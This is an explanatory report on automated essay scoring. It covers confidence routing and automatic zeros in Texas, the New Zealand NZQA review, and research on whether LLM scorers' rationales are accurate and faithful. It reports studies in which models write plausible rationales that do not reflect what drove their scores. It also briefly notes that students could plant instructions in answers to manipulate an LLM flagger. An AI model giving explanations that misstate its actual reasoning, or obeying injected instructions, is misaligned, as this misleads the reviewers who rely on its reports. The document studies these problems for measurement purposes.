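Retraining allows for the possibility that students answer a question differently in a real test than in a trial two years earlier, and that a new group of raters applies the rubric a little differently. The agency calls this "in-window" retraining, but it took place a few days after testing closed. The agency wants to get human scores sooner so that it can retrain earlier.

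The retraining data were also flawed because they consisted mainly of responses on which two human raters had agreed, which made human agreement look higher than it was. The agency therefore used the full random sample to calculate human agreement on the short answers. But the retrained engine had still learned from a sample with too few disputed responses. Cambium also used part of that sample to build the model that predicts confidence, which needs examples of difficult responses above all.

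The system sends only some scoring disagreements to an expert. Two people read every essay that goes to human scoring, and an expert settles any difference of more than one point on either trait. For short answers, only 25% get a second human reading, and an expert settles any disagreement. The other 75% normally depend on one reader, and a difference between that reader's score and the engine's does not trigger another review.

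### Zeros without a human check

Six of the engine's nine condition codes led to a score of 0 with no human check. They covered blank responses, refusals such as "I don't know", responses mainly in Spanish, responses with too few words, repeated text, and essays copied from the passage or the question. An essay counted as too short if it had fewer than nine words, and as copied if 80% of it exactly matched the test material.

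These rules affected about 10% of essays, or about 320,000, and nearly 16% of grade 3 essays. Very short essays made up 4.7% of all essays, and copied essays made up 3.9%.

The random sample apparently did not cover the essays given automatic zeros either. In grade 3 it contained 8.5% of all essays, which is about a tenth of the rest. The proportions for other grades fit the same pattern.

Most of these zeros are probably right. An eight-word essay can hardly have an introduction and a conclusion, and even a longer essay can earn a 0 under the Texas rubric if it lacks them. The rule for copied text is more doubtful, because a 300-word essay that is 80% copied may still contain about 60 of the student's own words. Having a person score a small random sample of the automatic zeros would show how often a reader would have given a point.

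The state's public descriptions gave a different impression. In its December 2023 account of the scoring process, the Texas Education Agency wrote that responses with condition codes go to trained human scorers. The agency's letter to school districts, *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), repeated this and specifically included responses with just a few words or mostly copied text. The procedure may have changed before the spring test, or the earlier descriptions may have been too general. The technical report suggests the second, because it dates the routing decisions to work on spring 2023 data.

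Each year after the test, Texas does have content experts review another kind of answer. These are "text entry" answers, in which students type a number, a word or a phrase, and the engine does not score them. Menchaca (2026), in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, reported that the latest review raised scores on about 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams. That figure does not measure the accuracy of the automatic zeros, but the review shows that a check of this kind is feasible on a large scale.

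The three codes that did lead to human scoring produced very different results. One identified responses with many words that were missing from the engine's training sample. Experts gave 97–100% of these a 0, depending on the question, and the agency is considering whether to stop sending them to people. The retrained engine gave this code to about 65,000 responses, so if 1% deserved a point, about 650 responses would lose it without human review.

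A second code, for unusual scores, flagged very short essays that had scored above the minimum and essays on which the engine's two internal models differed by more than one point. The experts' scores for these essays varied too widely for any single automatic score to be right for all of them. In grade 6, the experts gave 48% of them a 0 for ideas and 14% a 5 or 6 out of 6.

The third code came from a statistical model that predicts when a human would call a response unscorable. Most questions had too few examples to train this model, and it flagged only 538 responses.

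### How the engine calculates confidence

An engine's confidence is a number its developers calculate. In Texas, the calculation starts with the engine's two internal models, which estimate the probability of each possible score. For essays, one model learned to predict the first rater's score and the other learned to predict the second rater's. The engine combines their estimates to find the most likely sum of the two scores.

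For example, suppose each of two models gives a 90% probability to a 2 and 10% to a 1. The most likely sum is 4, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If each model instead gives 50% to a 1 and 50% to a 2, the most likely sum is 3, with a probability of only 50%, and sums of 2 and 4 each have a probability of 25%. The engine reports a single score in both cases, although the second score is much less certain.

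Cambium then fits a probit regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, on responses that already have human scores. The outcome is whether the engine's score matched the final human score:

$$P(\text{match}) = \Phi(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n)$$

The x values describe the pattern of the models' outputs, and the b values are weights that the regression estimates. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. A total of 0 becomes 50%, and a total of 1.28 becomes 90%. For essays, Cambium calculates a value for each trait, puts the two values on a common scale and adds them. An essay with a very uncertain score for conventions may therefore not be flagged if its score for ideas is very certain.

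The last step turns the result into a percentile, which is a rank rather than a probability. The engine therefore flags the bottom 10% of responses to each question, however well or badly it scores that question. On a one-point question in grade 9, the engine matched the human score on 95.1% of the low-confidence responses, so people read about 75,000 answers and found roughly 3,700 mismatches. On a two-point question in grade 7, it matched only 55.7%, and people found 31,000 mismatches in about 70,000 answers. A fixed probability threshold would have sent readers fewer responses to the first question and more to the second, but it would also have made the workload harder to predict.

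### Agreement on the two Texas samples

For short answers, the table gives the average over all 16 questions. For essays, it gives the range across the eight grades.

| Measure | Random sample | Low-confidence sample |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers: exact agreement, engine and human | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Short answers: exact agreement, two humans | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Short answers: QWK, engine and human | 0.86 | 0.61 |
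| Short answers: QWK, two humans | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Essay ideas, 0–6: exact agreement, engine and human | 49–59% | 33–50% |
| Essay ideas, 0–6: QWK, engine and human | 0.86–0.92 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Essay conventions, 0–4: exact agreement, engine and human | 54–61% | 27–44% |
| Essay conventions, 0–4: QWK, engine and human | 0.81–0.88 | 0.38–0.67 |

On the random sample of short answers, the engine matched the human score more often than a second person did. On the low-confidence sample, it matched the human score less often than the second person did. The confidence model therefore identified many responses that people could score more consistently than the engine. People also agreed with each other less often on this sample than on the random one, so some of the responses were difficult to score.

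The fall in QWK somewhat exaggerates the difference, because human scores on most low-confidence essays were less spread out than on the random sample. But exact agreement also fell, and the engine's average score was sometimes far from the human average. On one two-point question in grade 10, the engine's scores for low-confidence answers averaged 1.17, compared with 1.41 from human raters. On another in grade 3, the engine's average was too high, at 1.34 compared with 1.15.

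All the questions met the agency's standards on the random sample. That sample includes the responses Cambium used to retrain the engine, which could make the engine look better than it is. The effect seems small, because exact agreement on short answers that Cambium kept out of the training averaged 87.8%, slightly higher than on the full random sample.

The random sample was also large enough to check groups of students separately. The engine met the standards for nearly all groups and questions. One exception was a two-point question in grade 10. On that question, the engine matched the human score less often than two people matched each other, by 5.8 percentage points among students still learning English and 5.5 points among boys. Both gaps exceed the agency's limit of 5.25. A sample of low-confidence responses could not support this comparison, because the engine might flag one group's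 responses more often than another's.

The agency concluded that the system was accurate, reliable and fair. It is considering whether to use only the retrained engine to flag responses, which would send fewer to people. To keep human scoring at 25%, it could then raise the confidence threshold or enlarge the random sample. Raising the threshold would probably lead to more corrected scores, while enlarging the random sample would give better evidence about the scores that nobody reviews.

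More recent accounts of the Texas system are less detailed. The agency told The Austin Chronicle (*Making the Grade*, 2026) that it trains the engines on 3,000 human-scored essays. If an engine does not match human scoring closely enough, the agency pauses scoring, has the engine reprogrammed and rescores the affected responses. Menchaca (2026) reported in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that people still review about a quarter of the scores.

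### Errors made with high confidence

In the invented example, most of the errors were among the confident scores because that group was much larger than the one people read. This can happen even when a confidence model works as intended.

The Texas figures give a rough estimate of how many large scoring gaps human review misses in a real test. In the random sample of grade 6 essays, the engine's score for ideas differed from the human score by at least two points on 12.9% of essays. If that rate held for all 356,000 essays without a condition code, about 46,000 had such a gap. Human readers found about 20,000 of these through low-confidence routing and another 4,600 through the random sample. That leaves about 21,000, or roughly 8% of the essays that no person read.

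In this case, routing low-confidence scores to a person caught fewer than half of the large gaps between engine and human scores. Some of those gaps are not engine errors, because the human score is the sum of two readers' scores, and a different pair of readers would often have produced a different total.

Errors that the engine shares with its human raters are particularly likely to come with high confidence. The confidence model is trained on whether the engine matched a person, not on whether the score was right. If the engine has picked up a bias from its raters, every shared mistake counts as a match, and the confidence model learns to give such scores high confidence.

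An engine may also give a confident score to a kind of response that was missing from its training. The response's features may resemble those of a good essay even though a reader would immediately see that the content is nonsense. A condition code helps only if the response has the oddity the code describes.

A former Texas grader told The Austin Chronicle that students who write in a "flowery way" might get lower scores than they deserve. This is only a suspicion, and sending reviewers only the essays scored with low confidence would be a poor way to test it. Reviewers could test it better by collecting essays in that style at every level of confidence and scoring them blind.

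Appeals show that errors also get past the selection rules in practice. According to Menchaca, Texas raised more than 13,300 reading scores after rescoring requests in 2026. Computers had given 58% of the original scores, and people had given the rest.

### Relative and absolute confidence thresholds

A programme with a long testing period cannot know which responses are in the bottom 10% for confidence until all of them have arrived, but it can't leave its readers idle until then. One solution is a relative threshold, which flags the lowest 10% in each batch as it comes in. An absolute threshold would use the confidence values of all the responses.

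A fixed threshold and a relative one can flag different essays when one batch has more uncertain scores than another. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 scores in the first batch are very uncertain, and 150 of the 1,000 in the second. A relative threshold that flags the most uncertain 10% sends 100 essays from each batch to readers. That includes 50 essays from the first batch whose scores are fairly certain, and leaves out 50 from the second whose scores are very uncertain.

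In 2025, researchers compared the two thresholds on ten questions from a large testing programme, each with 70,000 to 75,000 responses. The thresholds flagged mostly the same responses. Cohen's kappa between them ranged from 0.90 to 0.98, and their overlap, measured by F1, ranged from 91% to 98%. On the question with the lowest overlap, each threshold flagged about 6,800 responses, including about 600 that the other did not flag.

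The relative method tended to flag responses with slightly higher confidence, as the example suggests. If you picked one flagged response from each method at random, the one from the relative method would have the higher confidence between 50% and 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the methods did not differ.

These results are good evidence that a programme can work in batches without greatly changing which responses people read. However, the flagged responses were not checked against expert scores, so the results do not show whether either method finds the responses that need review. They also do not show whether reviewing a tenth of the responses is enough, because both methods flagged about that share.

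### The New Zealand review

New Zealand selects responses for human marking mainly by risk. *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026) examined 32,406 responses from the first 2026 session of a national writing assessment. Each student answers two questions, and each answer gets a score from 0 to 4 for accuracy, content, language and structure. Human markers scored these responses without seeing the engine's scores.

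The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) chose about 30% of all scripts for human marking, where a script contains one student's two answers. It used three groups:

- about 5,500 scripts that the engine had flagged for low confidence or a safety concern
- up to 1,000 scripts to which the engine had given very low or very high scores, mainly 1s or 4s
- about 10,000 scripts near the cut scores.

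The first group differed from its Texas equivalent because the flag comes from a large language model that checks for problems such as off-topic writing. "Low confidence" therefore means something slightly different in the two systems.

On individual criteria, the engine and the human marker gave the same score 79.6% of the time, and the mean quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.763. On the total out of 16 for each answer, exact agreement fell to 40.1%, but QWK rose to 0.872. We would expect both changes when four scores are added together. If errors on the four criteria were independent, all four scores would match on 0.796⁴, or about 40%, of answers. The close fit is partly luck, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. The engine's total was within one point of the human total on 84.5% of answers.

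Large errors were rare. About 254 of 129,624 comparisons on individual criteria differed by two points or more, including 19 that differed by three or four. Dong and Darr suggest investigating these cases, especially any the engine had not flagged, and they identified three to send to NZQA.

The results also show a weakness of choosing responses for review because the engine gave them extreme scores. On the first question in the first week, human markers gave 1,044 answers a 4 for structure, but the engine gave 652 of those a 3. Reviewing only the answers that the engine scored 4 would have missed all 652. They were found because NZQA had selected their scripts for other reasons.

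Another of the engine's faults would be hard to find by reviewing any of the three groups. Human scores for content, language and structure correlated moderately with one another (0.61 to 0.63), while the engine's correlated much more strongly (0.90 to 0.93). The engine therefore seems less able than human scorers to recognise an answer with good ideas and poor structure. Such an answer may get an ordinary total score and not be flagged for review. Dong and Darr suggest adding training examples in which students did well on one criterion and badly on another.

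### Why the New Zealand sample cannot measure overall accuracy

The New Zealand engine matched human markers on 79.6% of criterion scores in the scripts that people read, but its agreement across all scripts may be different. NZQA chose those scripts because of their flags and scores, and the other 70% may be easier or harder to score. Overall agreement could range from about 24%, if the engine matched a human marker on none of the scores in the unread scripts, to about 94%, if it matched on all of them. Neither extreme is plausible, but we cannot work out the true figure from this sample alone.

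Overall agreement could be higher or lower than 79.6%. The sample contains all the flagged scripts, which may have lowered its agreement rate. But these were only about a third of the sample. Most of the rest were near the cut scores, where the reviewers thought agreement was high, so they may have raised the rate.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. Exact agreement on individual criteria rose from 72.7% in the second session of 2025 to 79.6% in the first session of 2026, after NZQA retrained the engine. But the earlier sample had no group for extreme scores, and NZQA selected it using scores from a different engine. Retraining may well have helped, but a change in how responses are selected could raise agreement even if the engine stayed the same. The questions and students also differed between the two sessions.

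Dong and Darr considered the engine fit for continued use. Their main recommendation on measurement was to add a random sample of about 500 to 1,000 scripts, possibly with two human markers for each. If true agreement is about 80%, a sample of 1,000 scores would estimate it to within about 2.5 percentage points, and a sample of 500 to within 3.5. That is precise enough for most decisions about the engine, but the targeted groups would still be needed because, at the rate of large errors found in the review, 1,000 scripts with eight criterion scores each would contain only about 16 large errors.

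The reviewers also recommended changes to the three groups. In the second session of 2025, 1,360 of the flagged scripts, about a quarter, were empty. A simple program could identify these and leave markers more time for real writing. The reviewers also recommended that the flag cover students who copy the question or the marking criteria. They warned that, because a language model produces the flag, a student might write instructions in an answer to manipulate it, although they thought this fairly unlikely.

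For high scores, NZQA had selected scripts with totals of 30 to 32 out of 32. The reviewers suggested starting at 28, the total for a student who gets two 4s and two 3s on each answer. This would bring in more scripts on the border between a 3 and a 4, where the engine needs better examples.

Their most debatable suggestion is to review fewer of the scripts near the cut scores, or to show markers the engine's score instead of having them mark blind. They proposed this because agreement was high, and the savings could be considerable, since these scripts account for about 60% of the human marking. But the review gives no separate agreement figures for this group, in which a one-point error is most likely to change a student's result. If markers saw the engine's score, their marks would also no longer be independent evidence of its accuracy. NZQA could reduce the group more safely once it had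 used a random sample to estimate how many wrong results the change would let through.

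## Checking a score against its rationale

Once a programme has chosen a response for review, an expert has to decide whether its score is right. If the LLM scorer or human rater gave a rationale for the score, the expert can also look for where the scoring went wrong.

### A review procedure

The review can run in six steps.

1. Score the response blind. The reviewer reads the response, gives it a score and notes the passages that support it. Seeing another score first tends to pull the reviewer towards it, an effect called anchoring. The notes are useful later because they can reveal evidence that the rationale leaves out.
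2. Reveal the machine's score and rationale. The blind score stays on record, even if the rationale changes the reviewer's mind.
3. Check each factual claim against the text. "The essay has no conclusion" and "the writer quotes the mayor" are factual claims, and the reviewer should be able to point to the words that make them true or false.
4. Check each judgement against the rubric level it cites. "The argument is well developed" is a judgement. The reviewer compares it with the rubric's description of that level and with the exemplars for the levels on either side.
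5. Ask whether the reasons add up to the score. A simple way is to cover the machine's score and work out from the rationale alone what the score should be. A rationale that lists only faults does not support the top score.
6. Record the cause of any discrepancy. It may be a false claim, missed evidence, a misread rubric level or a score that doesn't follow from the reasons. It may also be a rubric with two reasonable readings, or the reviewer's own mistake.

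Steps 3 to 5 are worth doing even when the blind score matches the machine's, because the reasons may still be wrong.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a case from the Thai bar exam that shows why the last step matters. Three examiners gave the same answer scores of 1, 7 and 8. They all accepted that its conclusions were correct, but the candidate had applied a section of the law without naming its number, and the marking regulation did not settle how much credit that deserved. Averaging the scores would give 5.3, which none of the examiners thought was right. A fourth reader would have had to choose between the same two interpretations of the regulation. Once someone has recorded the cause of the disagreement, whoever is responsible for the regulation can fix it.

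### A worked example

Suppose students write about whether a town should ban cars from its centre. They have two sources, a newspaper article and a council report. One criterion covers the use of evidence:

- 3 points for relevant evidence from both sources
- 2 points for relevant evidence from one source
- 1 point for mentioning a source without giving relevant evidence
- 0 points for not using the sources.

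An LLM scorer gives an essay 3 points. According to its rationale, the writer cites both sources, using the article's figures on air pollution and the report's findings on shop sales.

The expert has already scored the essay blind, giving it a 2 and noting two quotations from the article. After reading the rationale, the expert rechecks the quotation about shop sales. It comes from the article, where the journalist describes a study, but the student introduced it with "A study also found", which makes it sound like a new source. The council report doesn't mention shop sales, so the essay has quoted one source twice.

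Before changing the score, the expert looks for a paraphrase of the report elsewhere in the essay, since that would also earn the third point. There isn't one, so the expert lowers the score to 2.

Only step 3 finds this error. The rationale is correct that the evidence is relevant, and an essay with evidence from both sources would deserve a 3, so it passes steps 4 and 5. A reviewer who read the rubric and the rationale but not the essay would have approved the score. The expert records the cause as a false claim about the text and notes that the rubric was clear.

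### Four possible results

The score may be right or wrong, and so may the reasons. The same criterion can produce all four combinations.

| Result | What the essay does | What the machine gives |
|---|---|---|
| Score and reasons both sound | Quotes both sources | 3, because the essay quotes both sources |
| Sound score, bad reasons | Quotes the article twice and paraphrases the report | 3, because the second quotation comes from the report |
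| Wrong score, plausible reasons | Quotes the article twice and ignores the report | 3, because the essay quotes both sources |
| Score and reasons both wrong | Quotes the article twice and ignores the report | 1, because the spelling is poor |

The last case is the easiest to catch because a reader can tell, without opening the essay, that spelling has nothing to do with this criterion. When a wrong score comes with plausible reasons, as in the worked example, the reviewer has to check the essay itself.

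An error in the rationale matters even when the score is right. Here the automated scorer counted a second quotation as a second source. The score was still correct because the student also paraphrased the report, but the same mistake can produce a wrong score on another essay. If students see the rationale, it also misinforms them about their own work.

Agreement statistics count a correct score with a bad rationale as a success. Suppose an expert reviews 100 scores and agrees with 85 of them, but only 70 of those 85 have sound rationales. Exact agreement is 85%, and it would still be 85% if all 85 rationales were nonsense. QWK wouldn't change either, because its formula uses only the two sets of scores. To find the 15 bad rationales, the programme has to check rationales for scores that nobody disputes.

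### Comparing human and machine rationales by computer

Checking rationales by hand is slow, so some researchers have compared them statistically. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song studied emails that 30 American college students wrote in Chinese. The task came from an Advanced Placement exam and asked about climate change where the student lived. Two certified raters scored the emails from 0 to 6. One of them then gave seven language models the scoring guidelines and some scored examples, and asked them to score the emails on the same scale.

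The researchers used a language model called Sentence-BERT to turn each rationale into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared each model's rationale (X) with the first rater's rationale for the same email (Y) by cosine similarity:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{X \cdot Y}{\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert Y\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives average similarity separately for emails that the model and the first rater scored the same and emails that they scored one point apart.

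| Model | QWK with rater 1 | QWK with rater 2 | Similarity, same score | Similarity, one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

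The two raters had a QWK of 0.87 with each other, so GPT-4o agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Normalized mutual information measures how much can be learned about one set of scores from the other. By this measure, GPT-4o was also closest to the second rater, at 0.66, but GPT-4 was slightly closer to the first. These models are all old now, and with 30 emails, a few different scores could change their order.

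Hua and colleagues conclude that rationales were more alike when the scores matched, but in their own data, average similarity for six of the seven models was higher when the scores were one point apart than when they matched. The Gemini 2.0 figure, however, comes from a single email. Four models had emails with scores two points apart. Their average similarities ranged from 0.37 to 0.57, but each average came from only two to four emails.

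Models whose rationales were more similar to the rater's did not score more accurately either. OpenAI o1 had the highest similarity on matched scores but only the fifth-highest QWK with the first rater. GPT-4o had the highest QWK, yet its rationales were barely more similar to the rater's than those of Gemini 1.5, which had the lowest.

The researchers also reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and plotted them for each score level, using only the cases where the model's score matched the first rater's. At a score of 1, the models' rationales were widely scattered. At 5 and 6, the rationales from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 formed compact clusters. Hua and colleagues interpret this as closer alignment in reasoning. A simpler explanation is that strong emails have few faults to discuss, so most rationales list the same strengths in the rubric's words.

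Similar wording cannot show that a rationale is true. "The writer answers both questions" and "the writer answers neither question" contradict each other in nearly the same words, so their embeddings may be close. The researchers made this problem worse when they prepared the texts. They removed common function words with a standard list, which normally includes "not". They also removed all Chinese characters, so any phrase that a rationale quoted from a student's email disappeared before the comparison. The remaining text was mostly general comment, without the evidence a reviewer would want to check.

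There was no human benchmark for similarity either, because only the first rater's rationales were available. The o1 result of 0.60 would be impressive if two expert raters' rationales typically had a similarity of 0.50, but poor if they typically reached 0.80.

### Whether tutors' reasons account for their scores

People can also decide on a score first and find reasons for it later. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, looked for signs of this in 400 grading traces from 10 expert tutors. The tutors had marked 100 narrative essays by secondary school students on ten criteria worth 40 marks in total. Each trace contained the tutor's scores, written comments and highlighted passages, with each passage linked to a criterion.

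The researchers devised a formula to reconstruct a score from these parts, and then removed parts to see how much the result changed. The first step gives each criterion a value p:

$$p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{marks awarded}}{\text{maximum marks}}$$

Here n is the number of passages the tutor highlighted for that criterion. If there are none, p is 0. The second step multiplies each p by a weight and adds up the results. A criterion gets more weight if its p varies a lot between essays.

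Removing description, theme depth or characters lowered the reconstructed score by about 25% on average. Removing the opening, ending or plot lowered it by less than 1%, and removing highlighted passages had little effect. Talsania and colleagues suggest that the criteria are central to the score, while the passages may mainly justify a judgement the tutor had already made.

The formula itself largely explains the result for passages. Suppose a tutor gives 2 marks out of 3 for characters and highlights four passages. Each passage contributes two-thirds, so the average, p, is two-thirds. Removing passages leaves p unchanged until none remain, when it drops to 0. This would happen however carefully the tutor had used the passages to decide the score. The researchers also chose the high-impact and low-impact criteria using an earlier removal test, so the large difference between the two groups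 is not independent confirmation.

In a separate analysis, the number of passages highlighted for each criterion explained only 16% of the variation in total scores. One tutor highlighted four passages about characters in an essay and gave it a third of the available marks, but gave another essay full marks for theme depth after highlighting one passage. A tutor may highlight a passage for its faults, so a reviewer shouldn't trust a rationale more just because it contains many quotations.

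The tutors also explained their scores differently. One group cited an average of 1.68 passages per essay for accuracy, while the other cited 0.68 and spread its attention more evenly over the narrative criteria. Differences between tutors accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. Two experts' rationales would often differ, so a machine's rationale may differ from an expert's without being wrong.

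Talsania and colleagues say that their tests do not identify what caused the tutors' scores. To find the cause, researchers would need to change the essays or the marking conditions and see whether the scores changed, which is much easier when a machine does the scoring.

### The objection that a rationale may not reveal the cause of a score

The main objection to reviewing rationales is that an LLM scorer may generate the rationale after it has produced the score. The rationale would then describe the essay without explaining the score, and even a careful reviewer could not use it to check how the model scored the essay.

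A language model can write this kind of rationale even when it is poor at choosing scores itself. In *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, Do, Ryu and Lee (2025) showed essays and their human-assigned scores to the model Llama 3.1 70B and asked it for a one-sentence reason for each score. GPT-4 rated these rationales as more accurate, complete and specific than those Llama wrote when it also had to choose the scores. No people rated the rationales in this comparison. When Llama chose the scores itself, its average QWK with human scores was only 0.40.

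One of its rationales shows how little such a defence may prove. After being told that an essay about patience had received 4 out of 6 for conventions, Llama wrote that the student showed some control of grammar and spelling but made noticeable errors, such as "Being patience". The essay does contain that error, but Llama's sentence would fit a 3 equally well, and perhaps a 5.

The order of the score and rationale also matters. A language model generates text in sequence, so a rationale written after the score cannot have influenced it. Do and colleagues trained a smaller model to produce scores and rationales in both orders. Its average QWK was 0.71 when the score came first and 0.68 when the rationale came first. A version trained without rationales reached 0.66, so learning to write rationales helped the model score, especially when it wrote them after the score.

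*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the text that a model identifies as important affects its score. The models rated a teacher's feedback to students from 1 to 7, using transcripts of mathematics lessons rather than essays. The researchers asked each of nine models to list the ten sentences that had most influenced the rating, then deleted those sentences one by one and had the model rate the transcript again after each deletion.

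Deleting all ten listed sentences barely changed the ratings. The average rating fell by about 0.39 points for Qwen3 235B, the most responsive model, and by between 0.03 and 0.21 for the other eight. Deleting random sentences of similar length had even less effect on the three models tested this way, so the listed sentences did have some influence. The averages understate the individual changes, because some deletions raised a rating and others lowered it. A 15-minute stretch of a lesson may also contain many similar examples of feedback, so that losing ten sentences makes little difference. Still, a reviewer who assumed that the listed sentences explained the rating would usually have been wrong.

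Even when a rationale has a separate paragraph for each criterion, the model may not have judged the criteria separately. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) examined 25 small models as they scored responses from a Taiwanese test of academic English. They had a language model make copies of 26 strong responses, each worse on one criterion, such as grammar. By comparing the original and damaged versions, they found a pattern of internal activity for each criterion. They then added one of these patterns while a model was scoring a damaged response.

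If a model judged grammar separately, adding the grammar pattern should raise the score of a response with damaged grammar more than adding the vocabulary pattern would. But the matching pattern raised scores by only 0.007 points more, on scales with a maximum of 5 or 6, which was less than 2% of its total effect. The result was almost the same for the seven models whose scores agreed best with human scores.

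These were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and the largest had about 10 billion parameters. Most agreed only modestly with human raters. They wrote no rationales, so the study did not test whether a rationale matched the process behind the score. Its results may not apply to the much larger models that a programme would probably use today. Huang and colleagues add that the models may be reproducing the halo effect, in which a human rater's overall impression of a response influences the score for every criterion.

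Irrelevant information can change a rationale too. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked models to choose the better of two summaries and explain the choice. They kept the summaries the same but varied the labels identifying which one a language model had written. They used correct labels, swapped labels and an official-looking badge that meant nothing. The labels substantially affected the explanations. A note that a student is in an advanced class might similarly affect a model's explanation of an essay score.

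### What checking can still find

These studies give good reason not to treat a rationale as a record of how the model reached its score. But a reviewer's first task is to check whether the response deserves the score, which doesn't require knowing how the model reached it. In the worked example, the model may have awarded 3 points because it counted the second quotation as a second source, or it may have awarded them for some other reason and generated the claim about a second source afterwards. Either way, the claim is false, and the rubric gives the essay 2 points because it uses only one source.

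This reply justifies checking the facts in a rationale. A false claim shows that something is wrong with the rationale, but not what developers should change in the scorer. To find out whether the claim affected the score, they could delete the second quotation and score the essay again. If the machine still gave 3 points, the quotation was probably not the reason for the score.

A rationale can also mislead by leaving something out. It might list an essay's vivid opening and correct spelling as strengths but omit that the argument contradicts itself. The reviewer would find every claim true and might approve a score that was too high. The notes from the blind reading are the best protection against this, because they give the reviewer an independent list of what the rationale should have covered.

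Judgements are harder to check than facts. A reviewer can show that a quotation comes from the wrong source, but cannot point to a word in an essay that proves its ideas are "insightful" rather than "thoughtful". When there is disagreement over such a judgement, the reviewer can at least use the rationale to see which distinction is in dispute.

Factual errors may also be getting rarer. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) had language models grade students' reading reports in advanced software engineering courses. A manual spot-check of the Grok model's feedback found no factual errors. A spot-check can miss rare errors, and a reading report is easier to describe accurately than an essay that draws on several sources. But if the result holds more widely, reviewers will find fewer errors in step 3 and will need to spend more of their time on judgements and omissions.

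### Requiring evidence before the score

Having the model set out its evidence before it scores can make a rationale more useful. *AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into two steps. First, a language model reads the response and fills in a form based on the rubric, recording, for example, how many improvements a student suggests for an experiment. Then the model uses the completed form, the rubric and the original response to give a score.

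In one example, students had to say which plastic stretched the most and how to improve the experiment. A valid conclusion with two improvements earned 3 points, and a valid conclusion with one improvement earned 2. One student gave a conclusion and suggested stating what kind of plastic each sample was and how much weight was on each clamp. The form listed only the suggestion about weight, and the system gave a 2. An expert can see from the form that the system did not count the suggestion about naming the plastic, and might agree that it is not a real improvement or raise the score to 3.

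Wang and colleagues tested the method with three models on 6,656 school responses. The table shows each model's agreement with human scores (QWK) when it scored in one step and when it filled in the form first.

| Responses | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science answers | 0.70 → 0.72 | 0.15 → 0.26 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
| Biology answers | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.09 → 0.06 | 0.70 → 0.66 |
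| English answers | 0.54 → 0.63 | 0.35 → 0.45 | 0.42 → 0.49 |
| Essays | 0.25 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.19 | 0.43 → 0.58 |

QWK rose in nine of the 12 comparisons. The method helped all three models on the English answers and the essays, which had the most complicated rubrics. It helped least in biology, where scoring mainly meant counting correct points. Even with the form, no model reached the usual threshold of 0.70 on the essays. GPT-4o's exact agreement on them fell from 28.0% to 26.9%, although the paper's text describes a rise.

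The researchers also had two trained annotators check the forms by reading a fifth of the science and biology answers and listing what each one contained. The model was right about whether a science answer had a valid conclusion 90% of the time, but it counted the improvements to the experiment's design correctly only 72% of the time. In biology, its count of correct points was right for 86% of answers. So the forms need checking too, but this is quicker than checking a free-form rationale because each entry is a specific claim.

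The form does not rule out hidden causes, because the model still sees the whole response in the second step and may base its score on something else. Tapwal and colleagues tried a stricter design. Their model wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, then had to score from those notes alone, without changing them. This made its choices and explanations much less sensitive to misleading labels. However, if the notes leave out an important passage, the model cannot consider it when scoring.

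*Reliability by Design* (Mikaeili Barouq, 2026), a small Canadian study, applied a similar rule to 15 complete essays that Alberta had published as examples of different levels in its final English exam. The scoring system contained the official scoring guide word for word. It had to quote or refer to a specific part of the essay before making any judgement about it. It chose the overall level by ruling out levels that the essay did not meet, rather than by adding up points.

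The system judged each of 15 essays 10 times and matched the official level in 140 of 150 decisions, or 93.3%. But it always gave the same essay the same level, so all ten mismatches must have come from one essay, which means it got 14 of 15 essays right. With so few essays, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to almost 100%.

The task may also have been easier than ordinary marking. Examination boards tend to publish examples that clearly illustrate a level, and these essays and their official levels may have been in the model's training data. Mikaeili Barouq does not name the model.

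The comments are more useful evidence for reviewers. Teachers often gave their reasoning in professional shorthand, while the system more consistently named the criterion, quoted the essay and explained why the quotation met or fell short of the standard. When they disagreed, they usually cited much the same evidence but weighed it differently. The study did not run the system without the evidence rule, so it cannot show whether the rule made the levels more accurate. Researchers could test this by running the same model with and without the rule on unpublished essays.

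## Errors found in machine scores and in human scores

Checking a rationale shows what went wrong with one score, but to find recurring errors, researchers compare hundreds of machine scores with human scores. Several did this with LLM scorers in 2026. They mostly treated the human score as correct, so the errors they report are the machine's. No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools, reviewed its largest disagreements between AI and teachers and attributed most of them to errors by the teachers.

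### Three models mark university essays

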